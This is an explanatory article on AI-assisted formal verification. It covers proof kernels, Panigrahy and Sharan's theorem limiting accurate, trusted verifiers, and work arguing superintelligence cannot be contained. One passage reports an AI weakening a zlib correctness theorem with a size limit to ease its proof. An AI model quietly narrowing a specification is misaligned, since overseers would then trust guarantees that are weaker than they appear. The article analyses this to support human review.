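# Limits of AI-assisted program verification and the role of human oversight

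## How programs are proved correct, and what AI adds

Program verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program meets its specification, a statement of what the program should do, on every input the specification covers. Researchers have verified software for decades, but mostly small, critical pieces such as seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler that translates the C language into machine instructions. Few organisations could afford the labour. Large language models have changed that because they have become good at writing formal proofs. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who had largely left verification for software testing, dates the sharp improvement to the leading models of late 2025.

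### A small program and its specification

An introduction on the blog of Verus, a verification tool, starts with a faulty version of a program meant to return the larger of two numbers. It returns `b` when `a >= b` and `a` otherwise, so the result is always the smaller number. A test with the inputs 4 and 4 passes because either answer is 4, but a test with 4 and 3 fails. The programmer can add more tests, but the inputs are 64-bit numbers, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which is too many to test them all.

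A specification replaces the list of expected answers with a property: the result is one of the two inputs, and it is at least as large as each of them. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a corrected program and its specification look like this:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (c: int)
  ensures c == a || c == b
  ensures c >= a && c >= b
{
  if a >= b { return a; } else { return b; }
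}
```

The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold whenever the method returns. A specification can also contain preconditions, which limit the inputs it covers. A division routine, for example, would require a nonzero divisor. `Max` works for all integers and has no preconditions.

The specification needs both postconditions. Without the first, a program that returns |a| + |b| would meet it, and without the second, so would a program that always returns `a`. The official Dafny guide gives a similar example for absolute values, in which a method that always returns 0 satisfies a specification that requires only a result of zero or more.

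### What a proof looks like, and what a checker does with it

The proof that `Max` is correct has one case for each branch of the program. If a ≥ b, the program returns a, which is one of the inputs and is at least as large as both. If a < b, the program returns b, and the same reasoning applies with a and b swapped. Every pair of integers falls into one of these cases, so this short proof covers infinitely many inputs.

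Loops make proofs harder because the number of steps depends on the input. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that counts how many whole numbers x from 0 to L make ax² + bx + c divisible by d. A proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Finding invariants is often the creative part of the work. Here, a suitable invariant is that the running count equals how many of the values tried so far meet the divisibility condition. When the loop ends, the program has tried every value from 0 to L, so the invariant matches the specification. To show that the loop ends, the proof also needs a quantity that falls with each pass and cannot fall forever, such as the number of values left to try.

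For a machine to check a proof, someone has to write it in a formal language. In Lean, the program and the proof about it can read:

```
def larger (a b : Int) : Int := if a ≥ b then a else b

theorem larger_spec (a b : Int) :
    (larger a b = a ∨ larger a b = b) ∧
    larger a b ≥ a ∧ larger a b ≥ b := by
  unfold larger
  split <;> omega
```

The theorem states the specification, with ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and". The last two lines are the proof. They replace `larger` with its definition, split the problem into the two cases, and apply `omega`, a procedure for integer arithmetic, to each. These commands are called tactics. Each tactic produces part of a proof term, which is the full derivation in Lean's underlying logic.

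The proof term goes to the proof checker, or kernel, a small program that, according to the Lean manual, only checks proof terms. It tests whether each step follows, by a rule of the logic, from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. If `omega` had a bug and produced a wrong step, the kernel would reject the proof. According to the Rocq reference manual's *Introduction and Contents*, the Rocq prover divides the work the same way, so a faulty tactic cannot make its kernel accept an incorrect proof.

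Checking a proof is mechanical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, for any formal system an algorithm can decide whether a given finite sequence of formulas is a proof. Searching for a proof, however, may run forever.

Dafny hides more of this from the user. It turns the program and its annotations into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. For `Max`, the formulas amount to the two cases above, and the programmer never writes them down. This automation makes a failed verification harder to diagnose. The Dafny guide lists two main causes of an error. Either the code does not match the specification, or a property is true but the solver could not prove it. The guide says that telling them apart can be difficult.

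Four of the tools now in use with AI are:

- **Lean**, a theorem prover and programming language for both mathematics and software.
- **Rocq**, formerly Coq, the theorem prover in which researchers verified CompCert.
- **Dafny**, a programming language whose verifier tries to prove the programmer's annotations automatically.
- **Verus**, a verifier for programs in the language Rust, aimed at system software such as operating systems and file systems.

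### The AI-assisted process

Before AI, the proof took the most work. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof, and Donaldson recounts that adding one feature to the kernel took around a person-year of re-verification. The CompCert compiler has about 6,000 lines of code and 32,000 lines of proof. AI does most of this work in a four-stage process.

The process starts with a specification, which can come from several places. For *AutoSpec* (2026), people wrote specifications by hand for 159 programs, and coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) then tried to prove that the programs met them. Erfan and colleagues instead gave language models a task in plain English and had them write the Dafny specification along with everything else. An existing program can also serve as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*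 (2026), agents write a faster version and prove it equivalent to the original. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, similarly recommends in his essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) writing a slow program that is obviously correct and letting the AI prove that an efficient one matches it.

Next, the AI writes the proof, and often the code too. It rarely succeeds on the first attempt, so the verifier's error messages are usually sent back to the model after each failure, and it tries again. Erfan and colleagues measured the effect of this feedback on 11 programming problems, using seven models whose weights anyone can download. The models almost always failed when given only the problem description. Given the outline of the method and repeated rounds of error messages, GPT-OSS 120B went from no verified solutions to nine (82%), and Gemma 4-31B reached ten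 (91%). With so few problems, the improvement is more informative than the ranking of the models. Larger tasks remain harder. *Vero* (2026) has agents write both code and proofs for whole software projects in Lean, and the best configuration fully solved 27 of 43.

In the third stage, the kernel checks the proof. The kernel contains no AI and applies the same test to every proof, whether a person or a model wrote it. If the kernel has no faults, a model's mistakes can waste time but cannot get a false theorem accepted, which is why Donaldson calls the pairing of model and kernel "a marriage made in heaven". The check also removes the need for anyone to read the proof. In September 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model Claude had written largely on its own. The work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia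 University group whose members built the platform for the project. Anthropic reports that a machine rechecked all 29,511 theorems on which the result depends. Fermat's Last Theorem is pure mathematics, but a kernel checks theorems about software in the same way.

Last, a person decides whether to rely on the result. The Lean manual's section on validating proofs distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. A kernel settles only the first, so a person has to judge the second. If the specification is wrong, the proof establishes the wrong thing. Donaldson concludes that reviewing and testing specifications matters more than ever now that AI writes the proofs.

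De Moura describes an experiment that shows what such a decision involves. Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original data, at every compression level. The theorem covers only data smaller than 1024³ bytes, about a gigabyte, a limit the AI chose because it made the proof easier. The theorem also does not require the compressed file to be smaller than the original, so a pair of programs that copied the data unchanged would satisfy it. The evidence that the Lean version behaves like zlib came from the library's existing tests, which it passed. Someone who wants to rely on the new library has to know that the theorem has a size limit and does not guarantee compression, and can see both in its statement without reading the proof.

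The decision also depends on how much of the program the proof covers. The chapter *Preconditions (requires clauses)* in the Verus guide describes a marker that makes the tool assume that a function meets its specification without checking its code. Projects commonly use this marker for input and output.

### The answers a verifier can give

A verifier is any system that takes a program and a property and returns yes, no or "don't know". An AI model, a kernel and the loop between them together form one verifier. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim. Logicians call this soundness. An accurate system may still abstain by returning "don't know", which in practice usually means a timeout or a failed search for a proof.

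| Verifier's answer | The program is correct | The program is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | Error: approves a faulty program |
| No | Error: condemns a correct program | Right |
| Don't know | Abstention, no error | Abstention, no error |

In the table, "correct" means that the program has the property in question. An accurate verifier never makes either of the errors marked there. Accuracy competes with completeness, the ability to prove every true claim of a given kind, which for a verifier means answering yes to every correct program. Achieving both is difficult, though either is easy alone, since a verifier that always abstains is accurate and one that approves every program is complete.

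Everyday tools fit into the same table. A failed test is a "no", but passing tests leave the answer at "don't know" unless they cover every input. Proof tools mostly work the other way round. A finished proof is a "yes", and a failed attempt is a "don't know", even when the error message is worded as if the program were wrong.

### The classical limits

Four theorems from the twentieth century limit how far accuracy and completeness can go together.

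The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input. Faster computers and better algorithms cannot remove this limit, because the proof applies to all algorithms.

Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has it. "Returns the larger of its two inputs" is such a property, so no algorithm can sort all possible programs into correct and incorrect versions of `Max`.

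Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can apply. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The theorem states that any consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic has some statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. The logics of Lean and Rocq contain that much arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the theorem does not show that some truths are unprovable in every system. A statement that one system leaves undecided can be proved in another, since it can always be added as an axiom.

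By the second incompleteness theorem, no such system can prove its own consistency. A different system may be able to prove it, and mathematicians may have other convincing arguments for it.

Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out a single method that settles every case, but they do not identify a program that nobody can verify. The two-case argument above proves `Max` correct, even though Rice's theorem covers exactly that property. The theorems also allow a verifier that sometimes abstains, as long as it is right whenever it answers, and such a verifier can still answer often. Programs that prove termination work this way, and they have handled industrial code such as Windows device drivers. AI can make abstentions rarer by finding proofs that earlier tools missed, though Donaldson doubts that it changes the underlying limits of automatic verification. Panigrahy and Sharan add something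 the classical theorems do not supply, a concrete case that matters to the users of a given verifier. For any accurate verifier, they write down a correct program that it cannot approve.

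## The correct program that an accurate verifier cannot approve

The program at the centre of the theorem and the proof that it is correct each take only a few lines. Four definitions need most of the care: what an AI system is, when it is accurate, when people trust it, and what it would have to achieve to match human reasoning.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan define an AI system as one that takes an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains. Here the instance is a program, and the task is to determine whether the program is well-behaved, meaning that it finishes on every input. The system answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". It does not have to supply a proof, so the definition covers both a language model that gives only a verdict and a prover whose output is checked by a kernel. The system may also use randomness, so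 it can answer on one run and abstain on the next.

An accurate system may abstain but never makes a false claim. This requirement is strict for a randomised system, because every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct. A verifier that wrongly approves a program once in a billion runs is not accurate.

A group of people, H, trusts a system if every member of H assumes that the system is accurate. The theorem is the same whether that assumption comes from a mathematical proof, a long record of tests or a mixture of both. Accuracy is a fact about the system, whatever anyone believes. An accurate system may go untrusted because nobody has the tools to establish its accuracy. People can also trust an inaccurate system because their tests missed its failures or because they reasoned about it from a wrong theory. Trust comes in degrees in ordinary speech, but its only role here is to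 let people who trust a system use its accuracy as a premise in a proof.

A human-level reasoning system is one that can solve, with nonzero probability, every task instance that a human can solve and prove correct. A system that misses even one such instance fails the definition, however many harder instances it solves. Panigrahy and Sharan defend this strictness with a comparison to chess. They argue that if a supposedly human-level system struggled with positions that most players could solve provably and without much difficulty, it would lack some part of human cognition.

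In another respect, the definition is very lenient, because it concerns only which instances a system has some chance of solving. A verifier that answers "well-behaved" or "not well-behaved" by flipping a coin has an even chance of being right about any program, so it counts as a human-level reasoning system for this task. It is also inaccurate about every program, and the separate requirement of accuracy excludes such lucky guesses.

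Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) used the terms "safe" and "AGI" in the first version of *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, from September 2025. The version in the proceedings of FORC 2026, a symposium on responsible computing, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with references to human-level reasoning. The older terms are easy to misread, since "safe" meant only that a system makes no false claims, and such a system can still do harm. The first version also described trust as scientific acceptance of the system's safety. The FORC version ties trust to a particular group of people, which makes it clearer who can prove what.

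### The simple version

The construction descends from a well-known proof that no program can solve the halting problem. In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) find the familiar self-referential argument in a 1952 textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene, though textbooks usually credit the proof to Turing's 1936 paper. They point out that Turing's paper never uses the word "halt" and that he designed his machines to run forever. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide whether a program will keep producing digits forever, and then that none can decide whether a program will ever print a given symbol. The printing problem is equivalent to the halting problem, so Hamkins and Nenu consider a qualified credit to Turing reasonable.

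Strachey (1965) gave a short version of the proof in a letter to *The Computer Journal* titled "An impossible program". Turing had told him a proof in 1953, but he had forgotten the details. Suppose a test returns True for every routine that finishes and False for every routine that does not. Strachey defines a routine that applies the test to itself, loops forever if the result is True and stops if the result is False. Either result would be wrong, so no such test can exist.

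Strachey's test has two possible results. Panigrahy and Sharan keep his routine almost unchanged but let the verifier, A, answer "don't know" as well:

```
procedure Godel_program
    if A(Godel_program) == "well-behaved" then
        loop forever
    else
        return 0
    end if
end procedure
```

For this version, A must always finish and must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer about the same program. The program calls A on its own text. This is possible because a program can read its own source file, and a theorem of Kleene's guarantees that it can reconstruct its text even without one. The program takes no input, so it is well-behaved if it finishes when run.

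Suppose that A answers "well-behaved". The program then enters the loop and never finishes, so A has approved a faulty program.

Suppose that A answers "not well-behaved". The program goes to the `else` branch, returns 0 and finishes. A has rejected a correct program.

If A returns "don't know", the program again goes to the `else` branch and finishes. It is correct, but A has made no error because "don't know" is not a claim about the program.

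An accurate verifier must therefore abstain on this program, even though the program is correct. More computing time or a better proof search would not change this. If A answers "well-behaved", the program enters the loop and the answer is false, even if A has the entire argument above stored in its memory.

A person who assumes that A is accurate can prove the program correct. If A answered "well-behaved", the program would loop and the answer would be false. An accurate verifier gives no false answers, so A answers something else and the program returns 0.

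The simple version requires A to have a time limit and to be deterministic. Without a time limit, A could run forever on this program, and the program would then wait forever for A's result. The program would not be well-behaved, so A would not have failed to approve a correct program. If A were random, one run could return "well-behaved" to a user while the call inside the program returned "don't know", and the argument would have to account for probabilities.

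Trust also matters very little in the simple version, because the program has no input and anyone can run it and wait. The run takes only a few steps more than A does. If it ends, the program is well-behaved, whether or not A is accurate in general. To show that trust matters, Panigrahy and Sharan need a program with infinitely many possible inputs, since nobody can run it on all of them.

### The general version

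The second program takes two inputs, a program P and a trace T. A trace is the step-by-step record of one run of A on P, ending with A's answer. If A is a language model, the trace contains every calculation the model performed and every random choice of the next word. It is like the score sheet of a chess game. Anyone who knows the rules can use the sheet to check that each move was legal and see who won, even if they couldn't predict the moves or play the game again.

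Panigrahy and Sharan use the name Gödel program for this version too. With G as its short name, it reads:

```
procedure G(P, T)
    if T is not a valid trace of A run on P then
        return 0
    else if T ends with the answer "well-behaved" then
        if (P, T) is a valid input to P then
            return "Not" followed by P(P, T)
        end if
    else
        return 0
    end if
end procedure
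```

G does very little on most inputs. If it receives an arbitrary string in place of a trace, it returns 0. If it receives the program `Max` and a trace in which A approves `Max`, it stops without running anything, because `Max` takes two integers, not a program and a trace.

G does more when P accepts the same kind of input as G. Suppose P takes a program and a trace and returns the number of steps in the trace. If A approves P in a run of 5,000 steps, then G, given P and the trace of that run, runs P on the same pair and returns "Not 5000". G runs another program only when it is given a valid trace of A approving that program.

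Unlike the simple version, G does not contain or look up its own text. The self-reference occurs only when someone gives G to itself as the input P.

### Why an accurate verifier makes the program correct

Panigrahy and Sharan's first lemma states that if A is accurate, then G is well-behaved. To prove it, one has to show that G finishes on every pair (P, T). There are four cases:

- **T is not a valid trace of A run on P.** G finds this out by comparing each step of T with A's rules. T is finite, so the comparison ends, and G returns 0.
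- **T is valid but ends with an answer other than "well-behaved".** G reads the answer and returns 0.
- **T is valid and ends with "well-behaved", but P does not accept inputs of this form.** Checking the format of an input takes finite time, and G then stops.
- **T is valid and ends with "well-behaved", and P accepts the pair.** G runs P on (P, T), and this is the one place where G could run forever. But T records a run in which A approved P. Since A is accurate, P finishes on every input, including this one. G then puts "Not" in front of the result and finishes too.

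Only the last case depends on A's accuracy, and it requires only that A be right whenever it answers "well-behaved". G would still be well-behaved if A's approvals were reliable but its rejections were often wrong. This matters for proof tools because people use them mainly for their approvals.

### Why the verifier cannot approve it

The second lemma states that A can never output "well-behaved" for G. Panigrahy and Sharan prove it by contradiction. Suppose that A could. Then some valid trace, T<sub>G</sub>, would record a run of A on G that ends with "well-behaved". Now run G on the pair (G, T<sub>G</sub>) and follow the code:

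1. T<sub>G</sub> is a valid trace of A run on G, so G does not return 0 at the first test.
2. The trace ends with "well-behaved", so G goes on to check the format of the input.
3. G accepts a program and a trace, so (G, T<sub>G</sub>) is a valid input to G.
4. G returns "Not" followed by G(G, T<sub>G</sub>).

The expression G(G, T<sub>G</sub>) in the last step is the output of the current run. G is deterministic, so this input has only one output, x. Then x must be the same text as "Not" followed by x, which is impossible because no finite text is three letters longer than itself. So no such trace exists, and A never approves G.

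The statement of this lemma does not mention accuracy, but the proof depends on it. The contradiction arises only if G has an output on (G, T<sub>G</sub>), and without accuracy it may have none. To compute G(G, T<sub>G</sub>), the program first has to compute G(G, T<sub>G</sub>), so it recurses forever and never produces the output x needed for the contradiction.

An inaccurate verifier can therefore approve G. For example, a verifier that answers "well-behaved" to every program approves G after a very short run, which yields a valid trace. When G receives itself and that trace as input, it calls itself forever, so the approval is false. An accurate verifier cannot approve G, because its approval would guarantee that G finishes on (G, T<sub>G</sub>), and then the impossible output x would have to exist. The lemma should begin "If A is accurate", as the first one does. The theorem is unaffected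 because it already assumes accuracy.

The endless self-call also gives a more direct proof of the same result. If A approved G, G would run forever on some input, so the approval would be false, and an accurate verifier gives no false approvals. This argument would work even if G did not contain the word "Not".

By the two lemmas, an accurate verifier can neither approve nor reject G. The second lemma rules out approval, and the first shows that the answer "not well-behaved" would be false. The verifier must therefore answer "don't know" or run forever, which is equivalent for the user. Ruling out rejection requires the verifier's rejections to be reliable as well as its approvals. If only its approvals were reliable, it would still never approve G, but it might wrongly reject it.

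### What the traces achieve

Because G never runs A, the argument does not need the two conditions on the simple version. In the simple version, a verifier that ran forever would have made the program run forever too. G only inspects a finite record given to it as input. If A runs forever on some program, no finished record of that run exists, so any input presented as one fails the first test.

The argument also holds if A is randomised. A randomised verifier can produce many different traces for the same program, but each trace is a separate input to G, and G always does the same thing with the same input. If any possible run of A on G ended with "well-behaved", G would never finish on the trace of that run, and A would have some chance of making a false claim. An accurate verifier therefore approves G with probability exactly zero. This is why the theorem can rule out human-level reasoning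 even under the lenient definition, which requires only some chance of success.

Panigrahy and Sharan's argument also applies to any kind of system A, provided that a program defines it, so that G can check the steps of a trace. A large language model meets that condition, as does a conventional prover, although the model's traces would be enormous.

### At most two of the three

The main theorem for program verification follows from the two lemmas. Let A be accurate, and let H be a group of people who trust it. The first lemma assumes only that A is accurate. Everyone in H also assumes this, so they can repeat the four cases above and prove that G is well-behaved. By the second lemma, A has no chance of reaching that verdict, so it is not a human-level reasoning system. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that a system can have at most two of the three properties of accuracy, trust and human-level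 reasoning.

Two of the pairs are easy to illustrate. The verifier that always abstains is accurate, and people have good reason to trust it, but it solves nothing. The coin-flipping verifier counts as human-level, and some group of people might mistakenly trust it, but it is not accurate. For the remaining pair, the theorem implies that no one would trust an accurate, human-level system, and it leaves open whether such a system could exist.

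When more people come to trust an accurate system, its abilities stay the same, but more people can prove something that it cannot. Someone who does not trust A can still follow the four cases, but proves only that if A is accurate, then G is well-behaved. People in H trust A, so they conclude that G is well-behaved. If their trust is misplaced, that conclusion may be false, as it is for the verifier that approves everything.

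The undecidability of the halting problem already implies that an accurate verifier must leave some programs unsettled, but it leaves open the possibility that no person could settle those programs either. Panigrahy and Sharan rule this out. Anyone with the code of A can write down G. If A is accurate, G is correct, and anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove this in half a page.

Panigrahy and Sharan call their proof a restatement of Gödel's. The idea of explicitly constructing a case that a procedure misses is also old. In *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers* (1944), the logician Emil Post considered processes that generate whole numbers one after another, and claims of the form "process B never generates the number n". For any mechanical procedure that lists only true claims of this form, Post showed how to find a true one that it misses.

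His construction closely parallels G. He puts all the number-generating processes in a numbered sequence, then builds a process that generates the number n exactly when the list contains the claim that process n never generates n. This new process is itself in the sequence, at some place v. If the list contained the claim that process v never generates v, process v would generate v and the claim would be false. The list has no false claims, so this one is not on it. Process v therefore never generates v, and the missing claim is true.

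Post concluded that mathematical thinking "is, and must remain, essentially creative". Panigrahy and Sharan draw a narrower conclusion, about a particular system and the people who trust it. Post's method produces a claim for any list, but the claim is certain to be true only if the list contains no errors, and he added that there is no general method for checking this. Users of Panigrahy and Sharan's system have no such method either, but Panigrahy and Sharan define trust as assuming that the verifier is accurate. That assumption lets users prove the case the verifier misses.

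## How far the result reaches: other properties, time limits and probable answers

People who verify software usually want a guarantee that it returns the right result or avoids some dangerous state, not only that it finishes. Panigrahy and Sharan extend their theorem to such properties, to verifiers with a time limit, and to verifiers that are right only with some probability. In the last case, their proof establishes slightly less than the theorem states.

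### Any property of what a program does

The extension covers every property of behaviour to which Rice's theorem applies. These include functional correctness, meaning that a program meets its specification, and never entering a state that someone has defined in advance as harmful. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a `while` loop, and a verifier can determine these by reading the code.

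The construction needs one program that has the property and one that lacks it. For sorting, merge sort has it. Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. A program that returns its input unchanged lacks the property. With A as the verifier, a third program combines them:

```
procedure Sort(list)
    if A(Sort) == "sorts correctly" then
        return list
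    else
        return merge_sort(list)
    end if
end procedure
```

If A answers "sorts correctly", `Sort` returns the list [3, 1, 2] unchanged, so the answer is false. If A answers "does not sort correctly", `Sort` runs merge sort, which sorts every list, so this answer is also false. Only "don't know" involves no error, so an accurate A abstains. `Sort` then runs merge sort on every list, so anyone who trusts A to be accurate can prove that `Sort` is correct.

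As with the simple Gödel program, trust matters little here. The call to A does not depend on the list, so if A is deterministic, one run on [3, 1, 2] shows which branch the program takes on every list. Panigrahy and Sharan use traces only for the halting theorem. For other properties, the program calls A directly, so they again require A to finish on every input.

Panigrahy and Sharan also require that running A does not determine whether a program has the property. This always holds for sorting, because a call that finishes does not change what the program returns afterwards. The requirement matters for properties of the run itself, such as never sending data over a network. If A is a language model on a remote server, every program that calls A sends data, whatever A answers. A can then correctly answer that such a program lacks the property, and the argument fails. For harmful states,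 they therefore require that A never enter one. Their general theorem states only part of the condition, that running A must not give a program the property. The proof also requires that running A not take the property away, as it does in the network example.

### Verifiers with a deadline

The halting problem allows a program unlimited time, but users care about programs that finish soon. With a fixed time limit the problem becomes decidable, since anyone can run the program for that many steps and check whether it has halted. Panigrahy and Sharan show that for some programs an accurate verifier can do hardly any better than running the program.

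Here A receives a program, an input and a limit of T steps. It answers "halts within T steps", "does not halt within T steps" or "don't know". The program that defeats it can be written as follows:

```
procedure Late(P)
    if A(P, P, T) == "does not halt within T steps" then
        return 0
    else
        loop forever
    end if
end procedure
```

When `Late` runs on its own text, A has to predict that same run. Suppose T is one billion and everything `Late` does apart from running A takes c = 50 steps.

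If A answers "does not halt within T steps" after 400,000,000 steps, `Late` returns 0 at step 400,000,050, which is within the limit, so the answer is false. It is also false whenever A takes 999,999,950 steps or fewer to give it. If A answers "halts within T steps", `Late` loops forever, so that answer is false too. An accurate verifier that runs for at most T − c steps must therefore abstain.

People who trust A can still prove that `Late` does not halt within a billion steps. `Late` halts only if A has answered that it does not halt in time, and an accurate A gives that answer only when it is true. An ordinary computer runs a billion simple steps in about a second, so nobody needs the proof in this example. But the proof has the same few lines whatever the limit is, even with 10<sup>30</sup> steps, a run nobody could finish.

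The theorem rules out shortcuts, but it allows a slower verifier to get the answer right. Such a verifier could simulate `Late` for a billion steps, see that it has not halted, and answer "does not halt within T steps". By then more than a billion steps have passed, so `Late` returns 0 after the deadline and the answer is true.

A companion result covers programs that do halt in time. Suppose A always stops within a billion steps, and the program's branches are swapped. The program now returns 0 unless A answers that it always halts within 1,000,000,050 steps, in which case the program loops. If A is accurate, the program meets that deadline, but A has zero probability of giving that answer. This version also covers randomised verifiers, and it fits ordinary practice, where verification runs have a time limit.

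These results also apply to planning and to finding paths in a graph, because a program's run can be described as either. The program's states are positions, each step is a move, and the goal is a halted state. For any accurate, trusted and deterministic system, there is a planning problem that it cannot settle, even though a short proof shows that no plan exists. In the time-limited version, the graph has about T vertices and is given by a program that lists the neighbours of any vertex. The system needs almost T steps to find that the goal is unreachable.

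Many lower bounds on running time rest on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard. One such assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was shown to be false in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain form, and stated that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it with a proof in Lean, and Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on two computer scientists' blog, Computational Complexity, researchers had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis, including an exponential lower bound for Clique, the problem of finding large groups of mutually connected vertices in a graph.

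Unlike results of that kind, which have lost their support, Panigrahy and Sharan's bound still has its support because it assumes nothing about how hard any problem is. It compares the running time of A with that of a program that runs A, so a faster algorithm inside A speeds up both.

### Verifiers that are probably right

Accuracy is a strict standard for a system built on a language model, so Panigrahy and Sharan also consider calibration. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

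The definition of calibration uses the frequency of a randomised verifier A's answers as the forecast. If A answers "halts" about a program with some probability p above zero, the program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. For example, a verifier that answers "halts" on 70% of its runs is calibrated only if the program halts with a probability between 0.45 and 0.95. The same rule applies to "does not halt". If A always abstains on a program, the definition sets no requirement for that program.

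The theorem states that for every calibrated A that always finishes, there is a program that halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which A always abstains. Trusting A now means assuming that it is calibrated, and people who do so can prove that the program halts with at least that probability.

To contradict A, the program has to estimate how often A answers "halts", which takes more than one run of A. Panigrahy and Sharan borrow a method from the study of multi-armed bandits, which are slot machines with unknown payout rates. A best-arm procedure plays two machines repeatedly until it can identify the better one with a chosen level of confidence, here 99%. One machine is a fair coin, which wins half the time. The other is a run of A on the program's own text, which wins when A answers "halts". If the procedure picks A, the program loops forever, and if it picks the coin, the program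 returns 0.

The closer the two payout rates are, the more plays the procedure needs. Cutting the difference to a tenth multiplies the number of plays by roughly a hundred. With an exact tie the procedure may never stop, and Panigrahy and Sharan show that it then stops with probability at most 0.1. The possible cases are:

| How often A answers "halts" | Chance that the program halts | Chance that calibration requires |
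|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | At most 0.01 | More than 0.25 |
| Exactly half the time | At most 0.1 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Less than half the time, but sometimes | At least 0.99 | Less than 0.75 |
| Never | At least 0.99 | No requirement |

A calibrated verifier can only be in the bottom row. The proof works for any tolerance below 0.4, not just 0.25, because the mismatch is smallest at the exact tie, and even there the frequency and the true probability differ by at least 0.4.

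These cases show that A never answers "halts". Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A therefore abstains with probability 1, but it could still answer "does not halt" on up to about 26% of its runs and remain calibrated, because the program fails to halt with a probability of up to 0.01 and the tolerance allows A's frequency to be 0.25 higher. The mistake does not affect the conclusion about human-level reasoning, because people can prove that the program is at least 99% likely to halt, and A can never give that answer.

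A more serious weakness is that the definition counts abstentions against the verifier. Suppose A answers "halts" on 30% of its runs on this program and abstains on the rest. The program halts at least 99% of the time, so A's answers are very reliable. But the definition treats the 30% as a forecast that the program halts with probability 0.3, so it classes A as miscalibrated.

Even an accurate verifier can fail the definition of calibration. For example, if a program always halts and the verifier answers "halts" half the time and otherwise abstains, it makes no false claims but is outside the tolerance. Calibration in this sense is therefore not simply a weaker requirement than accuracy, although Panigrahy and Sharan introduce it as a relaxation. A definition that judged the verifier only on the runs in which it answers would avoid this problem, but the proof would not cover that definition.

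### Whether such programs occur in practice

Each of these programs exists only to defeat a particular verifier. A team verifying a file system has no reason to write one, and when its verifier abstains, the cause is a timeout or a failed proof search on ordinary code. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their results concern the worst case and that a system could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances". They argue that Gödel's and Turing's theorems also concerned the worst case and still established what is possible and what is not. They add, more speculatively, that once systems have general-purpose capabilities, self-referential calls to them may not be implausible.

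The comparison with Gödel and Turing shows that a worst-case limit can be important, but not how often it will occur in practice. A direct-call construction like `Sort` would arise in real software only if a program called the verifier on itself and misbehaved because the verifier approved it. Coding agents already call verifiers in a loop, and an agent that updates its own code, or a build system that verifies all its components, could easily call the verifier on itself.

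Misbehaving on approval is much less common, because software normally consults a verifier as a precaution and goes ahead only if the verifier approves. Suppose `Sort` ran merge sort when A approved it and returned the list unsorted otherwise. A would then be right whether it answered "sorts correctly" or "does not sort correctly".

A plausible exception is software that drops a safeguard once a verifier approves it. For example, a program might check each memory access as it runs and block any outside the permitted range, but skip these checks to save time if the verifier answers that the program never makes such an access. If the code contains a bug that the checks would catch, approval would switch the checks off and expose the bug, so an accurate verifier cannot approve the program. It abstains, the checks stay on, and the program is safe, as anyone who trusts the verifier can prove.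 The programmer has unintentionally written a Gödel program. The remedy is to ask the verifier about the version without checks. That version does not consult the verifier, so an accurate verifier can answer that it is unsafe.

An engineer might also build something like the trace-reading version of the Gödel program, such as a plug-in host that accepts a program together with a record of the verifier approving it as well-behaved. The host checks the record and then runs the program, giving it its own file and the record as input. If the verifier approved the host, the host could load itself forever, so an accurate verifier must abstain even though the host finishes on every input. If each plug-in has a time limit, the host finishes whatever it loads, and the verifier can prove this without relying on its own accuracy.

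In both examples, a modest change to the design avoids the gap. Without that change, the verifier abstains on a program that works, which inconveniences anyone who runs only approved software but does not let a faulty program through.

### Larger claims from the same mathematics

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) draws more sweeping conclusions about AI safety from undecidability. It considers a control program that must block a machine's actions when they would harm people and allow them otherwise. This program would have to decide, for any program and input, whether running that program on that input will do harm.

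No algorithm can detect in every case whether a program will do harm. For any program T and input I, one can build a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then carries out a harmful operation. The new program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so a method that detected harm in every case would solve the halting problem.

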